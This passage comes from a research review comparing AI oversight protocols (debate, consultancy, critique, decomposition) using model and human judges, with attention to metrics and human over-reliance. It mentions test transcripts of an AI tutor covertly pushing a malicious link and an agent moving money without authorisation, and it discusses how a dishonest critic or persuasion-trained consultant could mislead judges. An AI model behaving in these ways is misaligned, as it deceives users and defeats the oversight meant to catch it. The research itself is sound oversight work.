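They tested whether the critic was better than the judge by comparing the critic's macro-F1, based on whether it agreed with each answer, with the score of a judge that saw only the answer. The critic was clearly better in the three pairs that gained. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pair was only 0.7 points ahead. All five debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough to produce a gain.

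A further experiment fits this account. The researchers kept the larger Qwen pair's transcripts on code but replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model that had written the arguments. Debate's score barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837, while consultancy's rose from 0.692 to 0.805. Debate's advantage fell from 0.140 to 0.033 because the stronger judge could find most of the flaws alone.

Two transcripts show what checking a critique involves. One programming problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposed program refused only totals below n, so with three nodes it would try to reach totals of 3 or 4, which are impossible. When the judge saw only the program, it worked through the sample inputs and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge derived it again, made up a test that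 neither debater had tried, and rejected the program.

In the other case, a program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the correct output was 1. The critic identified that input as the problem. The gpt-oss judge then described a special rule for zero that the program did not contain, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

To see how common each pattern was, the researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. In the three pairs that gained, the judge did its own checking in 78% to 100% of these cases, depending on the format. With a critic, the rate fell from 67–82% to 16–31% for the gpt-oss judge, and from 61–67% to 25–53% for the smaller Qwen pair.

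The evidence for this second condition is weaker. No person checked a sample of Claude Opus's labels, and these rates leave out the verdicts the judge got wrong. The two pairs that did not gain also lacked both the critic's lead and the judge's checking, so five pairs can't show which of them mattered.

The June post casts more doubt on how much the judges were checking. On the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, even though this judge appeared to check its work in nearly every correct verdict. Part of that drop is presumably because the questions the critic gets wrong are also harder for the judge. Still, Elasky and colleagues write that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping". In the three pairs that gained in May, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so using the critic's opinion as the verdict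 would have scored about the same.

Having the judge follow the critic would be an efficient way to label answers if the critic is honest, but it would be poor oversight if the critic might lie, since the critic is the model the judge is meant to supervise. The judge and critic in every pair came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots. Elasky and colleagues agreed with a commenter who raised this point, and planned to test pairs from different families.

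The size of debate's gain over consultancy also depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt for code told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and check the program independently. Elasky and colleagues removed these and related instructions after finding that the judge sometimes invented bugs in correct programs, even when the proposer and critic agreed that the program worked. For the larger Qwen pair, the simpler prompt raised consultancy's score from 0.692 to 0.774 and debate's from 0.833 to 0.847, which cut the gain by about half, to 0.073. Elasky and colleagues regard this smaller gain as the more reliable estimate. For the gpt-oss judge, the simpler prompt lowered the score in all four formats, partly because more of its verdicts were malformed.

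### Why the results changed

It would be easy to conclude that better models rescued debate between February and May. But the two studies differ in many other ways.

| | February | May and June |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5-mini and nano, Qwen3 | Qwen3.5, Qwen3-4B, gpt-oss, Gemini 3 and 3.1, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 |
| Programming tasks | BigCodeBench+ | CodeContests+ |
| Puzzles | ARC-AGI | ARC-AGI-2 |
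| Mathematics | none | added in June |
| Proposers | one or two | one |
| Main score | accuracy | macro-F1 |

Half of February's comparisons used the two-proposer format, which produced the 11% figure. The researchers later abandoned the format because debaters scored only on their own answers have no reason to engage with each other.

Elasky and colleagues now attribute the 90% false-positive rate to faulty tests and unclear specifications. One task asked for a series of dates that included both end dates. For 1 to 10 January, that is ten dates, but the test expected nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten and the judge accepted them, so the benchmark counted both programs and the verdict as wrong. A more thorough review later found at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

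This explanation is plausible. If an answer marked wrong was actually right, a debate that convinced the judge of this would have raised the recorded false-positive rate. But the explanation differs from the one in the February post, which blamed gullible judges. The researchers also used another set of programming problems for their main experiments, so it is unclear how much of the 90% would remain if the tests were corrected.

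With one GPT-5 proposer and first speeches, debate trailed consultancy by 5.4 points of accuracy on ARC-AGI in February. On ARC-AGI-2 it later led by about 11 points with both the Gemini and Opus pairs. Faulty tests can't explain this reversal, because an answer to these puzzles is right only if it matches the target grid exactly. Both comparisons use one proposer and the same score, so the likely causes are the models, the prompts and the harder puzzles. The researchers changed all three together, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

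### The argument over "debate"

A reader commenting on *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that the protocol did not sound like adversarial debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The reply addresses him as Julian and mentions his debate experiments, so he is probably Julian Michael, whose team ran the human trial in which debate beat consultancy. He accepted that open consultancy may be a more realistic baseline, but argued that research on scalable oversight should test the adversarial case, because otherwise researchers are only trying out different ways of prompting a grader.

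The researchers agreed that their debates are not adversarial. Their prompts describe a "COLLABORATIVE" review in which proposer and critic can both win, and the critic loses if it disagrees with an answer that the judge accepts. For training, they propose rewarding one side and penalising the other when the two disagree. When the two sides agree, both lose if they are wrong, and otherwise neither gets anything. The researchers plan to train models under both this scheme and a strictly competitive one.

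The objection limits what the measurements can support, but doesn't undermine them. Nobody in these experiments was trying to fool the judge, unlike the dishonest experts in Michael and colleagues' trial. The May results are better read as a trial of critique assistance with a model judge, in which some judges also saw rebuttals. They show that an honest and more capable critic can help a weak judge, but not whether rebuttals would become useful if the critic or the proposer were dishonest.

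### Does macro-F1 favour debate?

The same commenter worried that macro-F1 might reward debate for making judges more balanced, even if they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. He had in mind a judge that guesses at random. Suppose there are 100 answers, half of them correct.

If the judge accepts 50 answers at random, it accepts, on average, 25 correct and 25 incorrect ones, so both F1 scores and their average are 0.50. If it accepts 90 at random, it accepts, on average, 45 of each kind and rejects five of each. F1 is then 90/140 = 0.64 for correct answers and 10/60 = 0.17 for incorrect ones, which averages to about 0.40. (The comment gives 0.18, which is roughly the score for incorrect answers alone.) Both judges guess at random and are right half the time, but the first scores 0.10 higher, a large difference next to gains of around 0.14.

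Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because a judge can achieve high accuracy without checking anything. A judge that accepted every answer from Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378. In their reply, they acknowledged that macro-F1 depends on how often a judge says yes, and calculated the effect for the larger Qwen pair on code. The judge accepted 79.0% of answers after debates and 86.4% after consultancies. Judges guessing at random at those rates would have macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, so the difference in acceptance rates explains about 0.01 of the 0.14 gap.

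They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of incorrect answers accepted

A judge that guesses at random has a J of 0, whatever its acceptance rate, and a perfect judge has a J of 1. Balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct answers and on incorrect ones, contains the same information, because J = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. Debate had a significantly higher J than consultancy in all five rows that the researchers count as gains. The table gives debate's lead over consultancy in percentage points.

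| Task and pair (debater / judge) | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | +14.0 | +10.8 | +14.0 |
| Puzzles, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | +15.8 | +10.9 | +13.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | +15.5 | +2.5 | +6.3 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | +6.4 | +5.0 | +5.8 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | +14.1 | +7.6 | +14.3 |
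| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | +1.4 | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.7 |

The reply holds up for code and puzzles, where macro-F1 and balanced accuracy give similar gains. For the larger Qwen pair on mathematics, the commenter's objection was stronger than the authors allowed, because a gain of 15.5 points in macro-F1 corresponds to only 6.3 in balanced accuracy and 2.5 in plain accuracy. Every figure in the table uses consultancy as the baseline, so none of them can be used to answer the separate objection that the gpt-oss judge did equally well on mathematics when given only the answer.

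*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general case for J, which is that macro-F1 changes with the share of correct answers in the test set even when the judge's behaviour doesn't. It describes two judges that look for rule violations among 1,000 responses, 83 of which contain one. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses, while Judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. A scores higher on J (0.61 to 0.49), but B scores higher on macro-F1 (0.71 to 0.68). In simulations, balanced accuracy identified the judge that was best at ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for accuracy. Macro-F1 is therefore a fairly good guide, but its scores can't be compared across test sets with different shares of correct answers.

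J also has a direct meaning when a judge's verdicts serve as rewards. Collot and colleagues show that if two models differ in how often they do something, the judge will measure that difference multiplied by J. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the error rates in the May paper imply roughly these values:

| Format | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 94% | 65% | 0.29 |
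| Consultancy | 95% | 61% | 0.34 |
| Critique | 95% | 30% | 0.65 |
| Full debate | 95% | 33% | 0.62 |

Suppose the proposer improves so that ten more of every 100 answers are correct. A judge using consultancy would accept about 3.4 more answers, while one using a critique would accept about 6.5 more. The critique nearly doubles the increase, almost entirely by helping the judge reject wrong answers, but the judge still accepts and rewards 30% of them.

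### Letting the models settle the question

Jiang and colleagues presented an even more cooperative protocol, called disagreement resolution, at a machine-learning conference in July 2026. Two models that have given different answers look for the crux of their disagreement, meaning the premise or step where they differ. In each of up to five turns, a model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge sees the whole exchange and then answers the question.

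They compared it with a debate in which neither model may change its answer, and with double consultancy, in which two models argue for their own answers without replying to each other. They used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two models had initially answered correctly. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B were the judges. The table shows accuracy, averaged over both judges and three question sets.

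| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate scored 49.2%, slightly below the 50% a judge would get by ignoring the arguments and tossing a coin between the two answers, one of which was always correct. Its large lead over no help is therefore misleading. Double consultancy beat debate in eight of the 12 combinations of judge, model pair and question set, which suggests that the exchange between debaters often made the judge's task harder.

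Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations, and in 11 when the researchers rebalanced the questions so that each model was initially right about half the time. Its overall lead over double consultancy is less secure because it comes entirely from one pair of models. With the other pair, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, disagreement resolution was slightly behind. Overall, it also did slightly worse than always taking the first answer of whichever model was more accurate on that set of questions, though a judge would not normally know which model that was.

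With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the arguing models, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues think stronger judges can learn from opposing arguments, while weaker judges benefit when the models have already resolved their disagreement.

The two models agreed on an answer in at least 96% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, then accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether that answer was right. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth, and they warn that the two may converge on a wrong answer. A judge that accepts nearly every agreed answer will almost never catch that error.

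## Human experiments that vary the form of AI help

People can also agree with an AI without checking its answer, as several of the model judges seem to have done. A few experiments test which kinds of help prevent this by giving people the same kind of question with different forms of AI assistance. The AI gives the answer it would normally give, so the experimenters don't choose when it is wrong. None of these experiments includes a full debate or plain critique assistance, but some conditions resemble a short debate or task decomposition.

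### Arguments for both answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people online to answer questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person got one question per subject, with two possible answers. They made a first guess, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and answered again, and were not allowed to use other sources. The researchers told them that the model was right most of the time but not always. When asked directly beforehand, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

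Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. This is roughly a one-round debate without rebuttals, followed by a consultancy in which the judge can ask questions.

On their first guess, people were right 55% of the time. After the conversation, accuracy was 73% among those who had read the arguments and 69% among those who hadn't, a difference that was not significant. Neither group beat the model's own accuracy of 75%, and the group without arguments did significantly worse than the model (p = 0.003).

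The arguments did help on the questions where the model was wrong (p < 0.001), though this test was not planned in advance, so the evidence is weaker than such a low p-value would normally provide. An effect like this would barely show in overall accuracy. If the arguments raised accuracy by 16 points where the model was wrong and changed nothing elsewhere, overall accuracy would rise by only four points, which is the difference observed. People who read both arguments also moved less towards the model's answer. On average, someone who started with 50% confidence in that answer would have ended at about 74%, compared with 83% without the arguments.

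Each person saw one question on which the model was wrong, and 72 of the 192 got it right. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them, the model had argued for the correct answer this time. In 40, people had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. Most of the other 12 were luck or slips. Looking for contradictions is a sensible way to question GPT-3.5, but it wouldn't work on a model whose lies or mistakes were consistent with each other.

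### Did earlier participants evaluate the model at all?

These results were less encouraging than those in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), in which people talking to a model did better than either the model or people working alone. Participants answered factual exam questions and questions about stories they didn't have time to read in full. Bowman and colleagues suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model contributed to this success.

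Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that, on the factual questions, longer conversations went with worse answers. People who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, and those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. The gap was larger in a replication with a stronger model (3.6 and 5.8). In the original data, people who sent no messages did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest a simple strategy that would explain this: people answer the question themselves if they know the answer, and otherwise accept what the model says.

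A person can score well without overseeing the model at all, by answering the questions they know and copying the model on the rest. Suppose each question has four options, and a person working alone knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest, which gives a score of 55%. The model is right 65% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person copies the model instead of guessing, the pair will score 79%. But once a model correctly answers every question the person knows, the pair scores the same as the model alone.

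The transcripts don't prove that people did this. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so a negative correlation could appear even if questioning the model helped. The correlation was also absent on the reading questions, where people could rarely have known the answer in advance. Still, the reanalysis shows that a human-AI pair can beat both of its members for reasons unrelated to checking.

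### A list of things to look up

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and let them search the web. They paid 106 freelancers in Britain at least $840 each to answer 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. For each question, people gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasons, and gave a second estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions. The setup is open consultancy, since GPT-4 chose which answer to defend.

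About half of the participants also received research guidance written by GPT-4. One question, for example, asked which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 chose the first and said that the second meant "scream". Its guidance suggested looking up:

- the two words that differed between the sentences (high priority)
- the opening phrase and the construction for "can only" (medium priority)
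- any better translation or relevant nuance (low priority)

This guidance was only partly task decomposition, because it split up the search for evidence but not the final judgment. Most of the suggestions were small checks that could be settled separately, but people could skip any of them and gave only a single probability for the whole answer. The guidance also contained a little critique, in a comment that GPT-4 seemed to have overlooked other possible translations.

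People with guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74% (p = 0.19). Among the first 67 participants, guidance significantly reduced accuracy (72% against 74%). That difference disappeared among the later 39, who received a bonus for each correct answer and were no longer asked to keep searching once they had reached a conclusion.

Somebody who always agreed with GPT-4 would have scored 75%. In the group without guidance, most people scored close to that, with a standard deviation of four percentage points, or about two questions out of 48. Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but with a standard deviation of 12 points, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. This group was small and not randomly assigned, so the evidence is weak, but seeing the answer may have lowered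 the best researchers' scores and raised the worst researchers' scores.

Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. A shorter conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), includes some of their explanations. One person who had found the legal question hard to understand wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Others had found nothing that contradicted GPT-4 and took this as confirmation. The guidance didn't correct for this. People with guidance trusted GPT-4 less than the other group did when it was right, and just as much when it was wrong.

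Part of the problem was the guidance itself. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the twelve questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the share was 55%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what good guidance could do.

Recchia and colleagues also tried a fuller decomposition with no human judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet divided an answer into facts, an automated checker searched the web for each one, and Claude combined the results into a verdict. This method did no better than asking a model the question directly.

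### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, tested more forms of help than any other study. It asked people to judge whether individual sentences were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini model gave to real users, and trained fact-checkers supplied the correct labels.

The assistant was an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether each claim was accurate, and gave a verdict on the sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the majority verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict as the assistant's confidence.

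Overall, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people working alone 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote among several people was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues raised overall accuracy to 89.3% by using human votes for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest.

They then tested whether AI help made people better at judging these difficult sentences. Of ten separate groups of about 72 people each, one worked alone and the others saw various parts of the fact-checker's output. One of these groups saw two complete outputs side by side, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and the other with arguments that it was not. Jain and colleagues compare this to a one-round debate in which both sides speak at the same time.

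| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus explanations and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

(The 45% is not in the paper, but follows from the other figures in its row.)

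Explanations and verdicts together helped most when the AI was right and did the most damage when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence didn't fix this, and a verdict with a confidence score but no explanation also caused significant over-reliance. A verdict alone led to a smaller drop that could have been due to chance. Only the quotations helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong. This may be because the fact-checker often found useful sources even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them.

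The overall gain from quotations (p = 0.023) is less certain than it looks, because the study compared nine kinds of help with no help. Even if none of them worked, there would be roughly a one in five chance of getting at least one result that strong. The over-reliance on explanations and verdicts is much better supported (p < 0.001), and it persisted when the researchers offered a bonus for accuracy.

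Showing people two opposing outputs removed both the over-reliance and the benefit. This group had the lowest accuracy of the ten, significantly below the group with quotations (p = 0.003) but not significantly below the group without help. People may have ignored what they saw. This was a poor test even of single-round debate, because the display had twice as much text as the next longest one and nobody had trained the model to argue for both sides.

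None of the ten conditions tested critique assistance in the usual sense, because no model commented on the flaws in a finished answer. The explanations did show people a ready-made decomposition that assessed each claim separately, but people rated only the whole sentence. Similarly, one group in He and colleagues' trial saw the AI's answers on the parts without judging the parts themselves, and that group also over-relied on the AI.

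How much of the AI's reasoning people should see depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with quotations alone, explanations and verdicts raised accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same on other sentences, quotations alone would be better when the AI was right less than about 74% of the time, and the full output would be better above that. Jain and colleagues deliberately gave people the sentences on which the AI was least reliable, so their result is a good reason to hide the verdict in uncertain cases, but not everywhere.

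### When practice replaces help

Jain and colleagues next collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations and took a majority vote on each sentence. Using these votes for the difficult sentences raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. However, the ratings without help came from an earlier round, and many of the people in the later round had done the task before.

In a third round, people working alone were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round, possibly because of practice. Combining their votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy, about halfway between the two earlier results. Quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences (p = 0.65), and the full output with confidence scores made people significantly less accurate (p = 0.004).

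A comparison of protocols could easily run into the same problem. If people judged critiques one month and debates the next, they might do better with debates just because they had become better judges. Random assignment within the same period avoids this. But a protocol that helps beginners may be useless to the experienced staff who would use it.

### Two candidate answers or a split question

A May 2026 study by Xu and colleagues compared two forms of help, including task decomposition, on the same questions. The questions ranged from reading comprehension to graduate-level science, and some asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini provided help on the questions where it was least confident.

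One group of 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Another group of 59 worked on questions that the model had split into parts, and answered the parts the model was unsure about. People in the baseline group could also get help from the web and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

| | All 122 test questions | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
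|---|---|---|---|
| No help provided | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two candidate answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Split question | 26.3% | 35.8% | 20.5% |
| AI alone | 37.7% | 100% | 0% |

No model argued against either of the two candidate answers, though offering two resembles the opening of a debate. The answers helped people significantly when the AI was right (p = 0.006) but not when it was wrong (p = 0.21). When it was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. They also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

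Two answers helped here mainly when the AI was right, whereas Recchia and colleagues' arguments for both answers helped where it was wrong. One likely reason is that the questions were of different kinds. When a question has only two options, people already know both possible answers, and the arguments give them reasons to doubt the model's choice. When a question is open or has many options, a short list narrows the search, which is useful only if the right answer is on it.

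Xu and colleagues write in their introduction that both forms of help raised accuracy, but their results show no overall gain from splitting the question. The results differed greatly between tasks. By majority vote, splitting produced 36 correct answers on the 105 test questions that weren't about suspicious behaviour, compared with 34 for people without help, 34 for people given two candidate answers, and 32 for the AI alone. These small differences could be due to chance. On the 17 questions about suspicious behaviour, splitting produced no correct answers, while people without help got nine right.

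The failure on those 17 questions came from the way the model split them. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click on a malicious link while discussing gardening. The model split this into ten questions about things like weeds and cat deterrents, and none of them asked about the tutor's behaviour. In another, an AI agent moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 questions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, all of which it answered itself with high confidence. Splitting a question this way is like checking the hotel's program with a list that leaves out the changeover rule.

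Splitting questions into parts worked best when the questions required several separate facts. On questions that needed web searches, the method gave correct answers 55% of the time by majority vote, compared with 45% for people without help and 30% for the AI alone. On reading comprehension, it gave correct answers 62.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people without help, but the AI alone also scored 62.5%, and the model passed only 0.5% of the parts to people. On graduate-level science, the method gave correct answers to one of 12 questions, while people without help got six right. The correct option always came first on the science questions, which someone choosing among the options could have noticed.

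Xu and colleagues argue that splitting caused less over-reliance because people answered the parts without seeing the model's answers. But they also write that the interface displayed those answers. If people did see them, something else must explain the result, possibly how seldom the method required people to do anything.

The final review that Shi and colleagues added in their October 2026 version might catch such failures, because the reviewer sees the original question again and may notice that none of the parts addressed it. But the reviewer also sees a finished AI answer before giving a verdict, which led to over-reliance in the earlier experiments.

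### Can people beat simple deference?

Because the AI in these experiments gives its own answer, always agreeing with it is a much stronger baseline than in experiments with assigned roles. People do better than this baseline only if the questions they get right and the AI gets wrong outnumber the questions they get wrong and the AI gets right.

In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people scored about four points below the model because they were right on 72 questions that it got wrong but wrong on about 100 that it got right. The same can be calculated for the other two studies, because both report separate results for when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The table gives approximate figures per 100 questions.

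| | Person right, AI wrong | Person wrong, AI right | Gain over always agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, both groups | 9 | 13 | −4 |
| Jain and colleagues, no help | 24 | 17 | +7 |
| Jain and colleagues, quotations | 25 | 13 | +13 |
| Jain and colleagues, explanations and verdicts | 18 | 8 | +9 |
| Xu and colleagues, no help provided | 12 | 21 | −9 |
| Xu and colleagues, two candidate answers | 15 | 15 | +1 |
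| Xu and colleagues, split question | 13 | 24 | −11 |

The rows can be compared only within the same study. Jain and colleagues' figures look better partly because they chose the confidence cut-off that gave the best combined result on the same sentences used to calculate the figures, and didn't test it on new ones.

Within each study, though, the table separates two kinds of improvement that accuracy combines. Compared with no help, quotations left the first column almost unchanged and reduced the second, so they mainly stopped people from being wrong where the AI was right. Two candidate answers also helped mainly in the second column. Both forms of help are useful for getting accurate labels, but an overseer is there mainly to catch the AI's errors, and neither clearly made people better at that.

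A realistic mix of right and wrong answers also has a drawback. If the AI is right 75% of the time, only a quarter of the questions test whether people can catch a mistake, so an experiment needs four times as many questions to include the same number of mistakes as it would if the AI were always wrong. Assigned roles are more efficient, and the two designs are probably best used together.

Another way to overcome deference is to choose better when to ask a person. Across all the questions that Xu and colleagues used to test this, the AI alone scored 68.9% and the best combination of people and AI scored 69.3%. On the 122 difficult questions, the AI scored 38%. Always picking the person or the AI, whichever was right, would have scored between 52% and 53% with any of the forms of help, so knowing whom to believe would have mattered more than the form of help. On the questions about suspicious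 behaviour, the AI's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance.

### No trained deceivers and no rebuttals

The AI's mistakes in these experiments were unintentional. No developer had trained the models to persuade the judge, and no one had asked them to hide an error. Xu and colleagues' study used transcripts of deceptive assistants, but the model that helped people with those transcripts was trying to answer correctly. Quotations might be much less safe if the assistant chose them to mislead, because a list of genuine quotations can leave out important evidence, as dishonest consultants did in Michael and colleagues' trial.

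The baseline was also weaker than it could have been. Recchia and colleagues credit the original definition of open consultancy to a 2024 proposal by Fabien Roger, in which the consultant chooses its answer and then trains on how convincing evaluators find it. This training would probably make its wrong answers harder to catch. Recchia and colleagues used a consultant without this training and still couldn't beat it. In the conference version, they write that they know of no published test in which any oversight protocol beat open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant.

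Jain and colleagues' results don't clearly show that quotations help people more than consultancy does. People who saw only quotations did significantly better than people who saw a verdict with a confidence score (p = 0.043), but a verdict without an argument is very different from consultancy. The full output with explanations was much closer to consultancy, and the quotations' advantage over it was not significant.

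The models in the debate-like conditions also couldn't answer the other side, point to a missing quotation, or narrow the dispute to one claim, which is how debate is supposed to expose a false argument. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, the person could question the model afterwards, but had to think of the questions alone. Carro and colleagues' debates included rebuttals, but their consultant argued for an assigned answer, so their result doesn't show whether rebuttals would help people outperform a consultant that is usually right.

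## Fitting different formats to one task and one score

The experiments so far use different questions, judges and scores as well as different protocols. An experimenter could remove most of these differences, but some are unavoidable. Applying all four protocols to the same flawed solution shows which differences can be removed and which can't.

A shop buys 50 coats for £80 each and marks them up by 25%. It sells 30 at the higher price, then cuts that price by 25% and sells the rest. How much profit does it make? A model gives this solution:

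1. The coats cost 50 × £80 = £4,000.
2. The marked-up price is £100, so the first 30 coats bring in £3,000.
3. The 25% cut cancels the 25% mark-up, so the other 20 coats sell for £80 each and bring in £1,600.
4. Sales total £4,600, so the profit is £600.

Step 3 is wrong because 25% off £100 leaves £75, so the last 20 coats bring in £1,500 and the profit is £500. To score every protocol the same way, the experimenter needs one number from each, the judge's probability that the solution is correct.

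| Protocol | Who chooses the answer | What the judge reads | Judgments | What usually comes out | What to add to get a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | The experimenter assigns £600 and £500, or one debater chooses and the other opposes | Both sides' arguments and replies | 1 | A choice between two answers | Ask for a probability, and allow for both answers being wrong |
| Consultancy | The experimenter or the consultant | A defence of £600, and perhaps replies to questions | 1 | A verdict on £600 | Ask for a probability |
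| Critique assistance | The model that wrote the solution | The solution and comments on its flaws | 1 | A list of flaws, a rating or a verdict | Ask how likely the solution is to be correct |
| Task decomposition | The model that wrote the solution | One step at a time | 4, plus perhaps 1 on whether the steps answer the question | A verdict on each step | Ask for a probability on each step, and choose a rule for combining them |

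A protocol is defined by who addresses the judge and whether the judge rules on the whole solution or its parts. The experimenter can hold almost everything else fixed, including the solution, the judge and the final question.

The choice of answer is the easiest to fix. One model can write the £600 solution once for every protocol to use, much as Elasky and colleagues showed the same answer in their four formats. In a debate, one side would defend this solution and the other would attack it, so the judge would no longer choose between £600 and £500. This setup also allows questions that both models get wrong. Jiang and colleagues excluded those by keeping only questions that exactly one of their two models answered correctly. That filter suits a choice between two answers, but it removes the questions where a critic would have to object to a mistake that both models make.

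The experimenter also has to decide whether the judge rates the answer or the reasoning. If a second mistake in the coat problem happened to bring the total back to £500, the solution would count as correct in a debate about the final answer but wrong in a step-by-step check.

### Combining the steps

Decomposition is the only one of the four formats that needs a rule for combining judgments. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 paper about training a model to check mathematical solutions, multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct. If a judge gives 0.95 to each of the three sound steps of the coat solution and 0.3 to step 3, the solution scores 0.95³ × 0.3, or about 0.26.

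The paper's human labellers marked steps only up to the first mistake, because a solution is correct exactly when it has no mistakes. This also avoids counting the same mistake twice. In step 4 of the coat solution, for example, the arithmetic is right but starts from the wrong total, so a judge who also marks that step wrong counts the earlier mistake again and lowers the product further.

Multiplying the numbers also makes sense only if each one rates its own step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) warns against multiplying numbers that forecast whether the whole solution will be correct. Suppose a judge reads a correct four-step solution and, after each step, gives forecasts of 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95. The last forecast already covers the whole solution, but the product is only 0.58. A person asked whether step 3 "looks right" could easily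 give a forecast instead of judging that step, so the wording of the question can change the score.

### Length and compute

An experimenter usually can't equalise both the amount of text the judge reads and the computation used to produce it. If the judge reads 500 words under every protocol, a debate will probably have used much more computation than a single critique. It seems best to fix reading time for human judges, because that is what will be scarce in oversight, and the total number of tokens for model judges. The study should also report whichever quantity it didn't fix.

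*Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026) shows how much can be learned from a budget control. Models graded attempts to replicate research papers against long checklists that experts had already filled in. In one condition, a single call to the model graded the whole checklist. In another, separate calls each saw the full submission but graded only part of the checklist. In a third, the single call had the same total budget as the separate calls combined.

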